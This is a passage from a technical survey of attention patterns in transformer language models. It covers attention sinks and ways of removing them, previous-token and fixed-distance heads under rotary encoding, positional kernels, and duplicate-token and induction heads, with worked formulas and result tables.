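If the sink exists because the weights must sum to 1, relaxing that rule should remove it. Kaul and colleagues did this with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{l\le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The 1 that softmax-1 adds to the denominator acts like an extra key with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. If a query has six keys with scores of −3, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.167. Softmax-1 gives each 0.038, so the six keys together receive only 23 percent of the attention. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies the removal of sink heads, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Miller.

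Kaul and colleagues trained two GPT-2-style models that differed only in their softmax function. With ordinary softmax, the first token received 46 percent of all attention and was the top key for 53 percent of query-head pairs. With softmax-1, the figures were 4 and 2 percent, and the model predicted text just as well. The drop in the top-key rate is especially useful evidence because, unlike a mean share, it doesn't depend on how unassigned attention is counted. In the example with six keys, the first token gets 3.8 percent of the available attention but 16.7 percent of the attention assigned to keys.

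Softmax-1 also removes the requirement that the exponential's weights sum to 1, but it could in principle work for some other reason. Gu and colleagues tested the requirement separately from the exponential by using a sigmoid instead, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. With the sigmoid, 0.4 percent of heads had a sink at the first token when the weights did not have to sum to 1, compared with 30 percent when they did. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to the sigmoid without the requirement reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45 to 2.5 percent and slightly worsened prediction.

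Newer models use related designs. OpenAI's gpt-oss replaces the added 1 in softmax-1 with the exponential of a learned number, called a sink parameter, so training can adjust how easily a head assigns less than its full attention to tokens. Fu and colleagues group DeepSeek-V4 with gpt-oss. Heads in these models still have surplus attention, but it goes to the parameter instead of a token, so a table of attention to tokens omits it.

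Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies each head's output, and Qwen3.5 and 3.6 do the same. Fu and colleagues show that an ordinary sink has almost the same effect. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is

$$o_i \approx (1-a_{i1})\sum_{j=2}^{i} \tilde a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \tilde a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{i1}}$$

A weight of 0.9 on the first token reduces the rest of the head's output to a tenth, just as a gate of 0.1 would. A head with an explicit gate doesn't need the first token for this.

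In the 15-billion-parameter model of Qiu and colleagues, separate gates for each head cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. A single gate value shared by all heads cut it only to 30.1 percent, which fits the idea that heads need to reduce their output at different times. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* tested gates in small models, where the share fell from 31.6 to 26.1 percent, well within the variation between runs. Those gates stayed mostly open, averaging 0.69 compared with 0.12 in the larger model, so the test doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' result.

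Further training can also remove the sink from an existing model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave every query-key pair in GPT-2 small an on/off switch, then trained the model to keep as few switches on as possible without predicting text noticeably worse. Only 0.22 percent stayed on. Attention to the first token stays high through the later layers of the original model, but in the sparse model it appears mainly in the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 onward. The switches act after softmax, so softmax may still assign the first token weight that a switch then discards.

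### Sinks at other tokens

A first-token count can miss a sink that forms elsewhere. The clearest case is a text that repeats a single token, on which Mistral and Llama models score zero. Attention averages value vectors, and averaging identical ones changes nothing, so every token's vector looks like a first token's. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* found that every position in such a text has the very large internal values that usually mark the first token. Attention then spreads over all the copies, and the first one gets too little to count as a sink.

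Adding one different token to the sequence limits this effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, only the copies before the different token keep the large values and act as sinks. If the different token is third, the two copies before it both act as sinks, and a first-token count includes only one of them.

Training data can move the sink too. Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones. In the resulting model, 14 percent of heads had a sink at the second token and 2 percent at the first. When they put a fixed token in the second or third position throughout training, the sink formed at that token. Researchers can detect these cases by calculating the sink metric for every position rather than just the first.

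### Position, token or neither

To separate the start token from the first position, *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* swapped the start token with the token at position 16 in texts of 64 tokens. The table gives the share of heads above the 0.3 threshold:

| Model | First position, normal text | First position, after the swap | Start token at position 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 91.8% | 76.0% |
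| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.8% | 88.6% | 43.1% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 98.3% | 16.8% | 63.8% |

In the Llama models, either the first position or the start token is enough to produce an attention sink. The two percentages for Llama 2 after the swap add up to 168, so at least 68 percent of its heads had sinks at both the first position and the start token. In Mistral, most of the sink moved with the start token.

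Removing the start token altogether gives a similar result. Peng and colleagues found that the share of heads above the threshold fell from 93.7 to 89.4 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, and all of the drop was in the first two layers. In Mistral-7B v0.3 it fell from 87.5 to 1.9 percent, and the model predicted the short test texts slightly better. The 97.5 percent that Gu and colleagues report for Mistral-7B therefore probably comes from text with a start token or from another version of the model.

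Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's behaviour to sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens, so later tokens cannot attend to the first. But Gu and colleagues trained small models with such windows and still found attention sinks at the first token when the window was large enough, so the window alone may not explain Mistral's behaviour.

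Even in the Llama models, the sink at the first position doesn't depend on the position number. These models encode position by rotating queries and keys, and *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. In Llama 2 the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell only from 93.1 to 92.7 percent. Being first matters in most of the models tested because the first token can attend only to itself. When the researchers imposed the same restriction on the token at position 16, in texts without a start token, the share of heads with a sink there rose from 0.7 to 84.0 percent in Llama 2, from 0 to 50.9 percent in Qwen2 7B and from 0 to 47.0 percent in Pythia 1B, but only from 3.7 to 15.1 percent in Mistral.

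In GPT-2 small, however, which has learned position vectors, the sink is strictly positional and doesn't depend on the token. When Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced the vector for position 1 with the one for position 2, attention to the first token fell from 56.3 to 1.7 percent. When they set the first token's own vector to zero, attention to it was still 56.1 percent.

A model trained without position vectors can still form a sink. Kaul and colleagues briefly trained two GPT-2-style models, and the first token received 17 percent of attention in the model with position vectors and 10 percent in the one without. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks form differently in different architectures, because each component they found necessary in GPT-2 is missing from some other model that has a sink. The same first-token share can therefore come from a learned position vector in GPT-2, a token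 that attends only to itself in Llama, or the identity of the start token in Mistral.

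## Attention at fixed distances, and how far position produces it

Apart from the first token, which is a fixed place in a text, the positional categories are fixed distances from the query. The most studied is the previous token, which receives 8.1 percent of the non-sink attention in Oskin's census of Mistral-7B. The previous token can receive attention because of its distance or because of which token it is, and a share of attention mass does not distinguish the two.

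### Loose and strict definitions

The loosest definition of a previous-token head requires only that its average attention be higher one token back than at any other distance. In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads meet this definition. The average can be very low, so the earlier example head with 0.04 of its attention on the previous token could qualify.

Few heads meet stricter definitions. In about nine, the previous token gets at least twice as much attention as any other distance. Only head 11 in layer 4 attends almost exclusively to the previous token, with about a hundredth as much attention at the second-highest distance. The random-token test by Yamagiwa and colleagues showed a similar gap between the top head and the rest.

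Attention to the previous token can be spread across several heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The model's strongest previous-token head, head 1 in layer 1, gives the previous token only about 60 percent of its attention, and other heads in the same layer also give that token a substantial share of theirs.

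To find out whether these heads share a mechanism, the researchers split the layer's weight matrices into simple pieces that they could remove separately. One piece of the query matrix mattered on 96.7 percent of tokens and one piece of the key matrix on 99.8 percent. Together they raise the scores of recent keys, at least weakly, in every head of the layer except head 4. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect.

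Bushnaq and colleagues also found weak evidence that the heads copy different information from the previous token, so several heads together may move more of it than one could. The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words. This draws attention to the most recent such token, at a range that varies between heads. A strict threshold would label only head 1, although the same weights produce the pattern in all the heads.

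### How rotation produces a fixed distance

Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which builds distance into the attention score, instead of learned position vectors like GPT-2's. RoPE groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed, and in the original design with 64 pairs, the fastest completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000.

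The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. If the query and key arrows of pair *ℓ* start at an angle *φ<sub>ℓ</sub>* to each other and turn by *θ<sub>ℓ</sub>* per token, the angle between them at positions *i* and *j* is *θ<sub>ℓ</sub>*(*i* − *j*) + *φ<sub>ℓ</sub>*. Adding up the pairs, and leaving out the constant divisor, gives the score

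$$s_{ij} = \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \cos\bigl(\theta_\ell (i-j) + \varphi_\ell\bigr)$$

where *A<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the product of the two lengths. Position enters only through the distance *i* − *j*, but the lengths and starting angles still depend on the tokens. The same distance can therefore produce very different scores for different words.

In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that heads with a fixed-distance pattern mostly lack this dependence. Before rotation, their queries or keys, and often both, are nearly the same for every token. If both are the same, *A<sub>ℓ</sub>* and *φ<sub>ℓ</sub>* are constant for the head, and the score depends only on distance.

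The cosines then have to add up to a peak at one distance. Suppose that a head has three pairs with *A* = 4, which turn by 1, 0.5 and 0.1 radians per token, and that their starting angles make all three cosines equal 1 at a distance of one token:

| Distance | Fast pair | Medium pair | Slow pair | Score | Weight relative to distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 9.7 | 0.10 |
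| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 9.7 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 4.4 | under 0.001 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.99 | 0.83 | 3.2 | under 0.001 |
| 13 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 8.7 | 0.04 |

The fast pair does the most to separate neighbouring keys. From distance 1 to distance 2, its cosine falls by 0.46, compared with 0.12 for the medium pair and less than 0.01 for the slow one. At distance 7, the fast pair has almost completed a turn, but the medium pair's contribution cancels its own. At distance 13, both are close to their starting angles again, which creates a small second peak. Such alignments are rarer with dozens of pairs.

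### Slash-dominant heads

A fixed-distance pattern appears as a diagonal stripe in the table of attention weights, so Cheng and colleagues call such heads slash-dominant. A head is slash-dominant at distance Δ if the average weight that queries give to the key Δ tokens back reaches a threshold *κ*:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T-\Delta}\sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{T} a_{i,\,i-\Delta}\right] \ge \kappa$$

Here 𝔼 stands for the average over texts. The researchers used 500 texts of 6,000 tokens each, set *κ* to 0.1 and left out the first four positions, where sinks would distort the average. At this length, 0.1 is more than 80 times what even attention would give. Their lists of heads add up to these counts:

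| | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 448 | 1,024 | 784 |
| Current token (Δ = 0) | 77 | 61 | 23 |
| Previous token (Δ = 1) | 39 | 50 | 86 |
| Δ = 2 | 6 | 7 | 43 |
| Δ = 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Δ = 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Between 5 and 11 percent of the heads are slash-dominant at the previous token, but few of them put most of their attention there. Only one of the 39 in Gemma and two of the 50 in Llama give it more than half of their attention on average. Some heads appear in several rows. Head 1 in layer 0 of Gemma is slash-dominant at every distance from 1 to 4, so its pattern is a band of nearby tokens.

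Cheng and colleagues did not test distances from 5 to 499, because they expect the effects of position and related meanings to be too hard to separate there. For distances from 500 to 5,000, they lowered the threshold to 0.001 and found stripes in Llama and Qwen, including one in Qwen at 1,934 tokens. The same mechanism seems to produce these stripes, but their average weights are around a thousandth. The explanation therefore covers the nearest few keys and some faint long-range stripes. It leaves out much of the nearby attention in Oskin's census, which falls in bands that reach 64 tokens back.

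### What random text reveals

To test whether the pattern depends on meaningful text, Cheng and colleagues measured the same heads on 6,000-token sequences of random tokens. Most kept at least half of their score, and many scored higher. These are some of the previous-token heads:

| Head | Ordinary text | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, layer 0, head 7 | 0.904 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 7B, layer 19, head 13 | 0.364 | 0.741 |
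| Llama 3 8B, layer 1, head 20 | 0.333 | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 13, head 13 | 0.664 | 0.904 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 0, head 6 | 0.655 | 0.572 |

The researchers conclude that the pattern is intrinsic to the model and independent of meaning. The result is good evidence that these heads don't need related words to attend to the previous token. But distance alone doesn't set the weights in Gemma's head 13, where the previous token gets about half as much attention on ordinary text as on random tokens. The content of ordinary text must draw weight to other keys.

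Cheng and colleagues measured how similar a head's queries are to one another, and did the same for its keys, by calculating the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along a single direction. This share is 1 if all the vectors are parallel. Averaged over a model's slash-dominant heads, it was above 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both. In head 26 in layer 14 of Llama 3 8B, a strong previous-token head, it was 0.965 for the queries and 0.788 for the keys, but only 0.271 for the internal vectors from which the head computes both. The head therefore discards most of the differences between tokens, but its keys still vary enough for their content to affect the scores.

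In layer 0 of Gemma and Llama, this similarity arises because all token vectors share a component in one direction, and the matrices of slash-dominant heads mainly amplify that component. Qwen adds a constant vector to every query and key, and this vector is large enough to make them similar.

The researchers also tested which rotation speeds matter. They divided the pairs into a fast, a medium and a slow band, stopped the rotation of six pairs in one band at a time and recalculated the attention to the previous token:

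| Head | Original | Six fast pairs stopped | Six medium pairs stopped | Six slow pairs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, layer 0, head 7 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 14, head 26 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 21, head 15 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |

For these strong previous-token heads, nearly all of the drop in score comes from changing the fast pairs, although Cheng and colleagues credit both fast and medium pairs. The fast pairs do not matter more in every head. The score of head 13 in layer 19 of Gemma fell from 0.364 to 0.282 whichever band they changed.

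### Finding the previous token without rotation

GPT-2's attention scores have no built-in measure of distance, so its previous-token heads must use other information to locate the key just before the query. Head 11 in layer 4 does not depend on the obvious method, comparing the learned position vectors. Its attention pattern barely changes when the position vectors are averaged in groups of ten, so that neighbouring positions in a group share the same vector.

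Earlier layers seem to provide the missing information. Some of their heads spread attention roughly evenly over all the tokens so far, and because that set grows by one at each step, their outputs vary with each token's position. Heads such as head 2 in layer 2 then give higher scores to later keys and a lower score to any key that matches the query. The causal mask removes the keys after the query, and the penalty for matching suppresses the query's own position, so the previous token usually has the highest remaining score. Head 11 in layer 4 combines the outputs of several such heads into a much cleaner pattern.

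The purest previous-token head in GPT-2 small therefore depends partly on token matching. It has difficulty finding the previous token when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the penalty applies to both copies.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B by how far they deviate from a prediction based on average attention. The top of the ranking includes a cluster of early-layer positional heads in GPT-2 but not in Gemma 2. The paper attributes this difference to Gemma 2's use of rotation, which changes queries and keys but keeps absolute position out of the value vectors.

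### Splitting scores into position and token

Because GPT-2 adds its position vectors to its token vectors, the scores in its first layer separate into positional and token parts. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, used this to study the heads from their weights, without running the model on any text. Let *e<sub>i</sub>* be the token vector at position *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>* the position vector. The model adds the two and divides the sum by *σ<sub>i</sub>*, the standard deviation of its entries. With *W* for the head's combined query and key matrix and *b* for a constant vector, the score before the usual division is

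$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j^\top + b\, p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

| Term | Depends on |
|---|---|
| *e<sub>i</sub>We<sub>j</sub>* | Both tokens |
| *p<sub>i</sub>Wp<sub>j</sub>* | Both positions |
| *e<sub>i</sub>Wp<sub>j</sub>* | The query's token and the key's position |
| *p<sub>i</sub>We<sub>j</sub>* | The query's position and the key's token |
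| *be<sub>j</sub>* | The key's token alone |
| *bp<sub>j</sub>* | The key's position alone |

In head 7, the two purely positional terms predict the average pattern well. The key-position term rises steadily through the text, and since the causal mask removes later keys, it is highest for the keys nearest the query. The term that compares both positions oscillates but is also high near the query. After softmax, their sum puts most of the weight on the last few tokens. Kamoda and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged the head's actual attention from position 500 over web texts.

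The positional terms of head 1 also favour nearby keys, but the head attends mainly to the current token because the token-token term is highest when the two tokens are identical. That term ranges from about −47 to 127 across pairs of tokens, while the position-position term varies by only about 40. GPT-2 small divides scores by 8 before the softmax, so a difference of 40 multiplies a weight by about 150, and a difference of 100 by about 270,000.

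In any one text, head 7's attention to the previous token also depends on whether the two tokens belong together. For the query "iens", the keys with the highest token-token scores in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens are "sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues also tested how well these scores separate common two-token sequences from other pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 averaged 0.88, the highest of the 12 heads, and head 1 averaged 0.40. Averaging attention over many texts smooths out these preferences, because the key just before the query is a different token each time.

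The researchers compared all six terms by removing one at a time and measuring how much the attention weights changed. Removing the token-token term, the key-token term or either positional term changed the weights a lot, while removing either mixed term changed them less. In head 7, the key-token term tends to be larger for rare tokens (its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68). Because the softmax depends on all the terms together, the effects of removing each term are not shares of attention and do not add up to 100 percent.

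The formula also does not fully separate token from position, because *σ* depends on both at once. The first position is the main exception, because its position vector has an unusually large spread, which amplifies its attention score. The method works only for the first layer, since later layers receive vectors that already mix token and position information. It does not apply to rotary models, which have no position vectors to separate.

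### Positional kernels

A positional kernel is the attention pattern that a head would show if every token were the same. To define it, suppose that the key at position *j* is the sum of a content part *u<sub>j</sub>* and a positional part *r<sub>j</sub>*. The exponential turns this sum into a product, so the attention weight becomes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\pi_{ij}\, g_{ij}}{\sum_{l\le i}\pi_{il}\, g_{il}}, \qquad \pi_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot r_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{l\le i} e^{q_i\cdot r_l/\sqrt d}}, \qquad g_{ij} = e^{q_i\cdot u_j/\sqrt d}$$

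The kernel *π* gives each key a starting share, and the content factor *g* raises or lowers it. Suppose the kernel gives 0.5 to the key one token back, 0.3 to the key two back and 0.2 to the key three back. If the content factor is 10 for the key three back and 1 for the others, the attention weights are 0.18, 0.11 and 0.71, so the head attends mostly to the key three back even though its kernel favors the previous token.

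GPT-2 small's first layer has three kinds of kernel. Heads 3, 4 and 7 favour roughly the last five tokens. Heads 5 and 11 have nearly even kernels, and in the other seven the kernel fades over about 50 tokens. These seven heads depend on position, but their kernels give the previous token only a few percent, so they are left out of a count of previous-token heads.

The spread of a kernel can be summarised as 1/Σ*π*², which equals *m* for a kernel spread evenly over *m* tokens. In the example, it is 2.6. By this measure, local kernels are most common in layers 2 to 4 of GPT-2 small. The well-known induction heads in layer 5 have almost even kernels, which fits heads that attend to a match wherever it occurs.

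The kernel is only as good as the assumption that content and position add up, and this fails in several places:

- **Normalisation.** GPT-2 divides the sum of the token and position vectors by a number that depends on both. In the first layer this number varies little, so the error is small.
- **Later layers.** Internal vectors can hold positional information that depends on content, such as which sentence of the text a token belongs to. Averaging the keys at each position over about 500 texts still gives an estimate, provided that the average content is the same everywhere. The start of a text breaks that condition, so the estimate has to leave out the first few positions.
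- **Rotation.** RoPE multiplies the key by a rotation instead of adding a vector to it, so the positional effect depends on the query and the key together. A single kernel is then a good description only if the keys before rotation are nearly alike, as they are in many slash-dominant heads.

Running a model on one repeated token does not avoid these problems in later layers, because in Llama and Mistral models every copy resembles the first token of a sequence.

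### Distance and absolute position

Rotary scores should depend on the distance between two tokens, not on where in the text they are. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested this on eight pretrained models by adding 16, 64 or 256 to every position number without changing the text. The attention scores changed substantially in the four GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, which use learned position vectors. In the four rotary models, from the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, the scores stayed the same except for rounding.

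The attention weights of a rotary model can still depend on absolute position, because later queries have more keys. If the score is a function *f* of distance alone, the weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{n=0}^{i-1} e^{f(n)}}$$

The numerator is the same for every pair at a given distance, but the denominator gains a term with each new token. Adding a constant to the position numbers does not reveal this growth, because it leaves the number of keys unchanged.

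Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, identify this growing denominator as one source of absolute-position information in rotary models. The other is the residual stream, where earlier layers can leave information that varies with position. To measure the total effect, they fitted a separate value for each distance, then calculated how much more of the variance absolute position explained. In the head with the largest effect, it explained an additional 5 percentage points in Llama 3.2 1B, 11 in Qwen2.5 3B and 24 in Mistral-7B.

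Most heads gained far less. The average gain in Llama was about 1.2 points, both on ordinary text and on random tokens. Nearly all of the effect came from the first 25 queries, and it was about four times as large for the first five as for the next seven. Ruscio and colleagues' results suggest that, beyond the first few dozen tokens, absolute position adds little to what distance already explains.

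A calculation for Gemma 3 gives a much larger number. Absolute query position accounts for 27 percent of the variance in that model's attention coefficients, about the same as in an untrained model. This figure has no distance baseline, and simple arithmetic can produce a large value. Suppose that the coefficients are the attention weights on all the keys that each query can see. At position *i* there are *i* weights that sum to 1, so their average is exactly 1/*i* whatever the head does. For a text of *T* tokens, the share of the variance that query position explains is then

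$$\frac{H_T - \frac{2T}{T+1}}{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2 - \frac{2T}{T+1}}$$

where *H<sub>T</sub>* is the harmonic number used earlier for chance shares. The numerator depends only on the length of the text. The denominator grows as the head concentrates its attention on fewer keys:

| Head, for *T* = 1,024 | Variance explained by query position |
|---|---|
| Even attention to all keys | 100% |
| All attention on the previous token | 0.5% |

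A head with no preferences gets the highest possible value, while a perfect previous-token head gets almost zero, even though its attention depends only on distance. An untrained model has learned no positional rule, but its early queries still have fewer keys and larger weights. The 27 percent therefore measures how much the weights vary with the query's position in the text, which partly reflects the number of available keys. It does not mean that 27 percent of the attention follows position, or that content explains the other 73 percent.

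### Why weight on the previous token is not enough

Two heads can have the same previous-token share for different reasons. One head might give the previous token 0.30 of its attention at every query. Another might give it 0.90 at the third of queries where the current and previous tokens are pieces of one word, and nothing at the rest. Both average 0.30, but only the first follows a positional rule of the kind some theories assume for a transformer's first layer.

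Even a share near 1 can depend on more than position. GPT-2's purest previous-token head, for example, relies on earlier heads that match tokens. A head with a low share can still follow a positional rule, because other keys in ordinary text can draw attention away from the previous token, as in the Gemma head whose score doubles on random tokens.

Experiments can separate the explanations by changing the tokens and the distance independently. On random tokens, the head with the constant 0.30 would keep its score, while the word-joining head's score would nearly vanish. If an unrelated token were inserted between "interpret" and "ability", a head that follows distance would move its attention to the inserted token, while a head that joins pieces of words would tend to keep attending to "interpret".

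## Attention to identical tokens and to what followed them

Some heads attend based on token matches, at any distance. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a duplicate-token head attends from the second "John" to the first. An induction head attends from the second "John" to "went", the token that followed the first. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found heads of both types while working out how GPT-2 small completes such sentences with "Mary". Both patterns account for a small share of attention in Oskin's census, but they can dominate individual heads.

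### Matching a token with its copies

A first-layer head can match identical tokens directly, because its queries and keys come from the token vectors themselves. Two occurrences of "John" start from the same vector. If the head's query and key matrices transform that vector similarly, the query at one "John" and the key at the other point in nearly the same direction, and their dot product is large.

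GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens but only 64 numbers in each query and key, so the tokens' directions can't all be perpendicular. A head can still pick out a matching token, because two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a dot product within about 0.125 of zero, while identical directions have a dot product of 1. If a head's score is ten times the dot product and one of the query's 200 keys matches, that key has an exponential of about 22,000. The other 199 add up to about 430, so the match gets 98 percent of the attention.

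The current token always matches itself, so a head that only matched identical tokens would attend entirely to the current token when that token is new. If the token had appeared before, the head would divide its attention equally among the current token and its *n* earlier copies, and the copies would together receive *n*/(*n* + 1) of the attention. Head 5 in layer 0 comes close to this. In the random-token test by Yamagiwa and colleagues, it attended almost entirely to the current token until the repeat began. It then gave the earlier copy 0.703 of its attention instead of the 0.5 expected from matching alone, so something besides the match must favour the earlier position.

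Head 5 spreads its attention fairly evenly over all copies, except for a few very common tokens such as commas. Head 1 in the same layer strongly prefers nearby copies. Head 10 puts only about a quarter of its attention on repeats. Wang and colleagues called it a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head because it also noticeably attends to the tokens between the two copies. On web text, they found that it attends strongly to the current token and, if that token is a repeated name, to the earlier copy. It did not stand out on random tokens, and Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced it with head 5 in their list.

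Wang and colleagues identified duplicate-token heads from their attention patterns and noted that they had not checked whether the weights compare tokens to detect duplicates. Kamoda and colleagues later analyzed the weights of the first layer and found evidence of this comparison in head 1, whose token-token term is highest when the two tokens are identical.

Attending to a copy of a token can give the model the copy's position, though it adds nothing new about the token's identity. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that carried different position information. The model's preference for the right name fell almost as much as when they replaced the outputs of the later heads that use this information. Substituting outputs from sentences with a different name in the same positions had little effect.

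### Why induction takes two steps

A first-layer head cannot use the preceding "John" to pick out "went". Its key at "went" depends only on that word and its position, so replacing "John" with "Peter" would leave the key unchanged. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that induction heads therefore don't occur in one-layer models.

With more layers, an earlier head can write the missing information into the vector at "went". Suppose that a previous-token head gives the key before position *j* a weight of *α*, and that a matrix *M* converts the token vector it finds there into what it writes. Leaving out position vectors and normalisation, the vector at *j* becomes *e<sub>j</sub>* + *αe<sub>j−1</sub>M*. A later head with combined query and key matrix *W* then computes the score

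$$s_{ij} = e_i W e_j^\top + \alpha\, e_i W M^\top e_{j-1}^\top$$

The first term compares the query's token with the key's own token, as a duplicate-token head does. The second compares the query's token with the token before the key. If *WM*<sup>⊤</sup> roughly preserves directions, the second term is largest when those two tokens are the same, that is, when *j* is an induction target.

The formula also shows why the strength of the previous-token head matters. If a match adds 10 to the score when *α* is 1, it multiplies the attention weight, relative to other keys, by about 22,000. When *α* is 0.5, the same match adds 5 and multiplies the relative weight by about 150. Several weaker previous-token heads can compensate if they write the same information.

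Evidence from trained models supports this account. Wang and colleagues changed what individual heads contribute to the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John". The largest effects came from head 11 in layer 4 and head 2 in layer 2, which both attend mainly to the previous token. Changing the input to the induction heads' queries had no significant effect.

Yamagiwa and colleagues used the model's weights, without running any text, to measure how much the directions one head writes to overlap with the directions another head's keys read from. In a two-layer attention-only model, the overlap was large for only two pairs, each consisting of a previous-token head and the strongest induction head. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 and head 6 in layer 5 also overlapped strongly with induction heads. The measure was less specific there, because the layer 4 head also overlapped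 strongly with many other heads.

Oskin used Mistral-7B's weights to trace which earlier heads write the information that later heads use in their keys. Of 248 such later heads, 167 have their strongest source in layer 0 or 1. Those sources give the previous token 0.49 of their attention on average, compared with 0.018 for heads in general.

When the current token is a second "John", an identical-token mask has a one at the first "John" and a zero at "went", the token after it. The mask therefore misses induction heads, even though they depend on a token match. In Mistral-7B, head 21 in layer 15 gives 29 percent of its non-sink attention to earlier copies of the current token and 3 percent to the tokens after them. Head 0 in layer 18 gives 1 percent to earlier copies and 51 percent to the tokens after them. Using only the identical-token mask, we would detect the first head but miss nearly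 all of the second head's token-matching attention. Adding an induction mask, which marks the tokens after earlier copies, captures that attention. Both masks can mark the same position when a word is doubled, so we count such positions only once.

The omission would be serious for heads that retrieve information from long texts. *HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B by how much they attend from a question to its answer in a text of 16,000 tokens. It describes the top 16 as token-matching heads and finds that such heads resemble induction heads in Llama and Mistral. The test used queries and keys before rotation, so the heads found the answers without information about distance.

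### Do duplicate-token heads test for membership?

In 2026 Balogh proposed that some duplicate-token heads answer a yes-or-no question: has this token appeared before? The comparison is with a Bloom filter, a data structure that records a set of items in a fixed number of bits. It never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes reports a new item as already present, and these false positives become more common as it fills up. With *n* items, *m* bits and *k* bits marked for each item, their rate is roughly

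$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

Balogh looked for heads in GPT-2 small that behave like this, using 100 sentences in which a word such as "doctor" occurs twice. Matched versions of these sentences either had no repeat or replaced the second occurrence with a synonym such as "physician". Another test kept the text at 200 tokens and varied the number of distinct words in it. A token that had not appeared before counted as a false positive if the head gave more than a tenth of its attention to the earlier text.

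| Head | Attention to the copy | Multiple of a random earlier token | Response to a synonym, relative to a copy | False positives, 5 distinct words | False positives, 180 distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 1 | 0.478 | 146 | 8% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Layer 0, head 5 | 0.452 | 74 | 1% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Layer 1, head 11 | 0.478 | 53 | 29% | 62.7% | 100% |
| Layer 3, head 0 | 0.277 | 51 | 25% | 100% | 100% |

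The top three heads gave the earlier copy of the current token just under half of their attention, close to the even split expected from a head that also matches the current token with itself. In ordinary text (761 Wikipedia passages), the same heads gave earlier copies 23 to 54 times as much attention as other tokens. Balogh found three such heads in GPT-2 Medium, 27 in GPT-2 Large and four in Pythia 160M, nearly all in early layers, and none in an untrained model with GPT-2 small's design.

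These results are good evidence that the heads match tokens, but weaker evidence that they act as Bloom filters. Balogh reports that the formula fits head 11 in layer 1 perfectly, with a capacity of about five bits. But the fit adjusts two parameters to match five measurements, three of which are 100 percent, so almost any curve of this general shape would fit. A head that matches loosely would also produce more false positives as the number of distinct words grows, because one of them is more likely to resemble the new token.

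The two heads in layer 0 have far fewer false positives than the Bloom filter formula allows for 64 bits, and Balogh does not settle how they achieve this. Ordinary attention can explain it, because a head keeps a separate key for every token and compares the query with each one, whereas a Bloom filter compresses the whole set into one array, where items interfere with each other. In the earlier calculation, 64 dimensions were enough to separate one match from 199 other keys.

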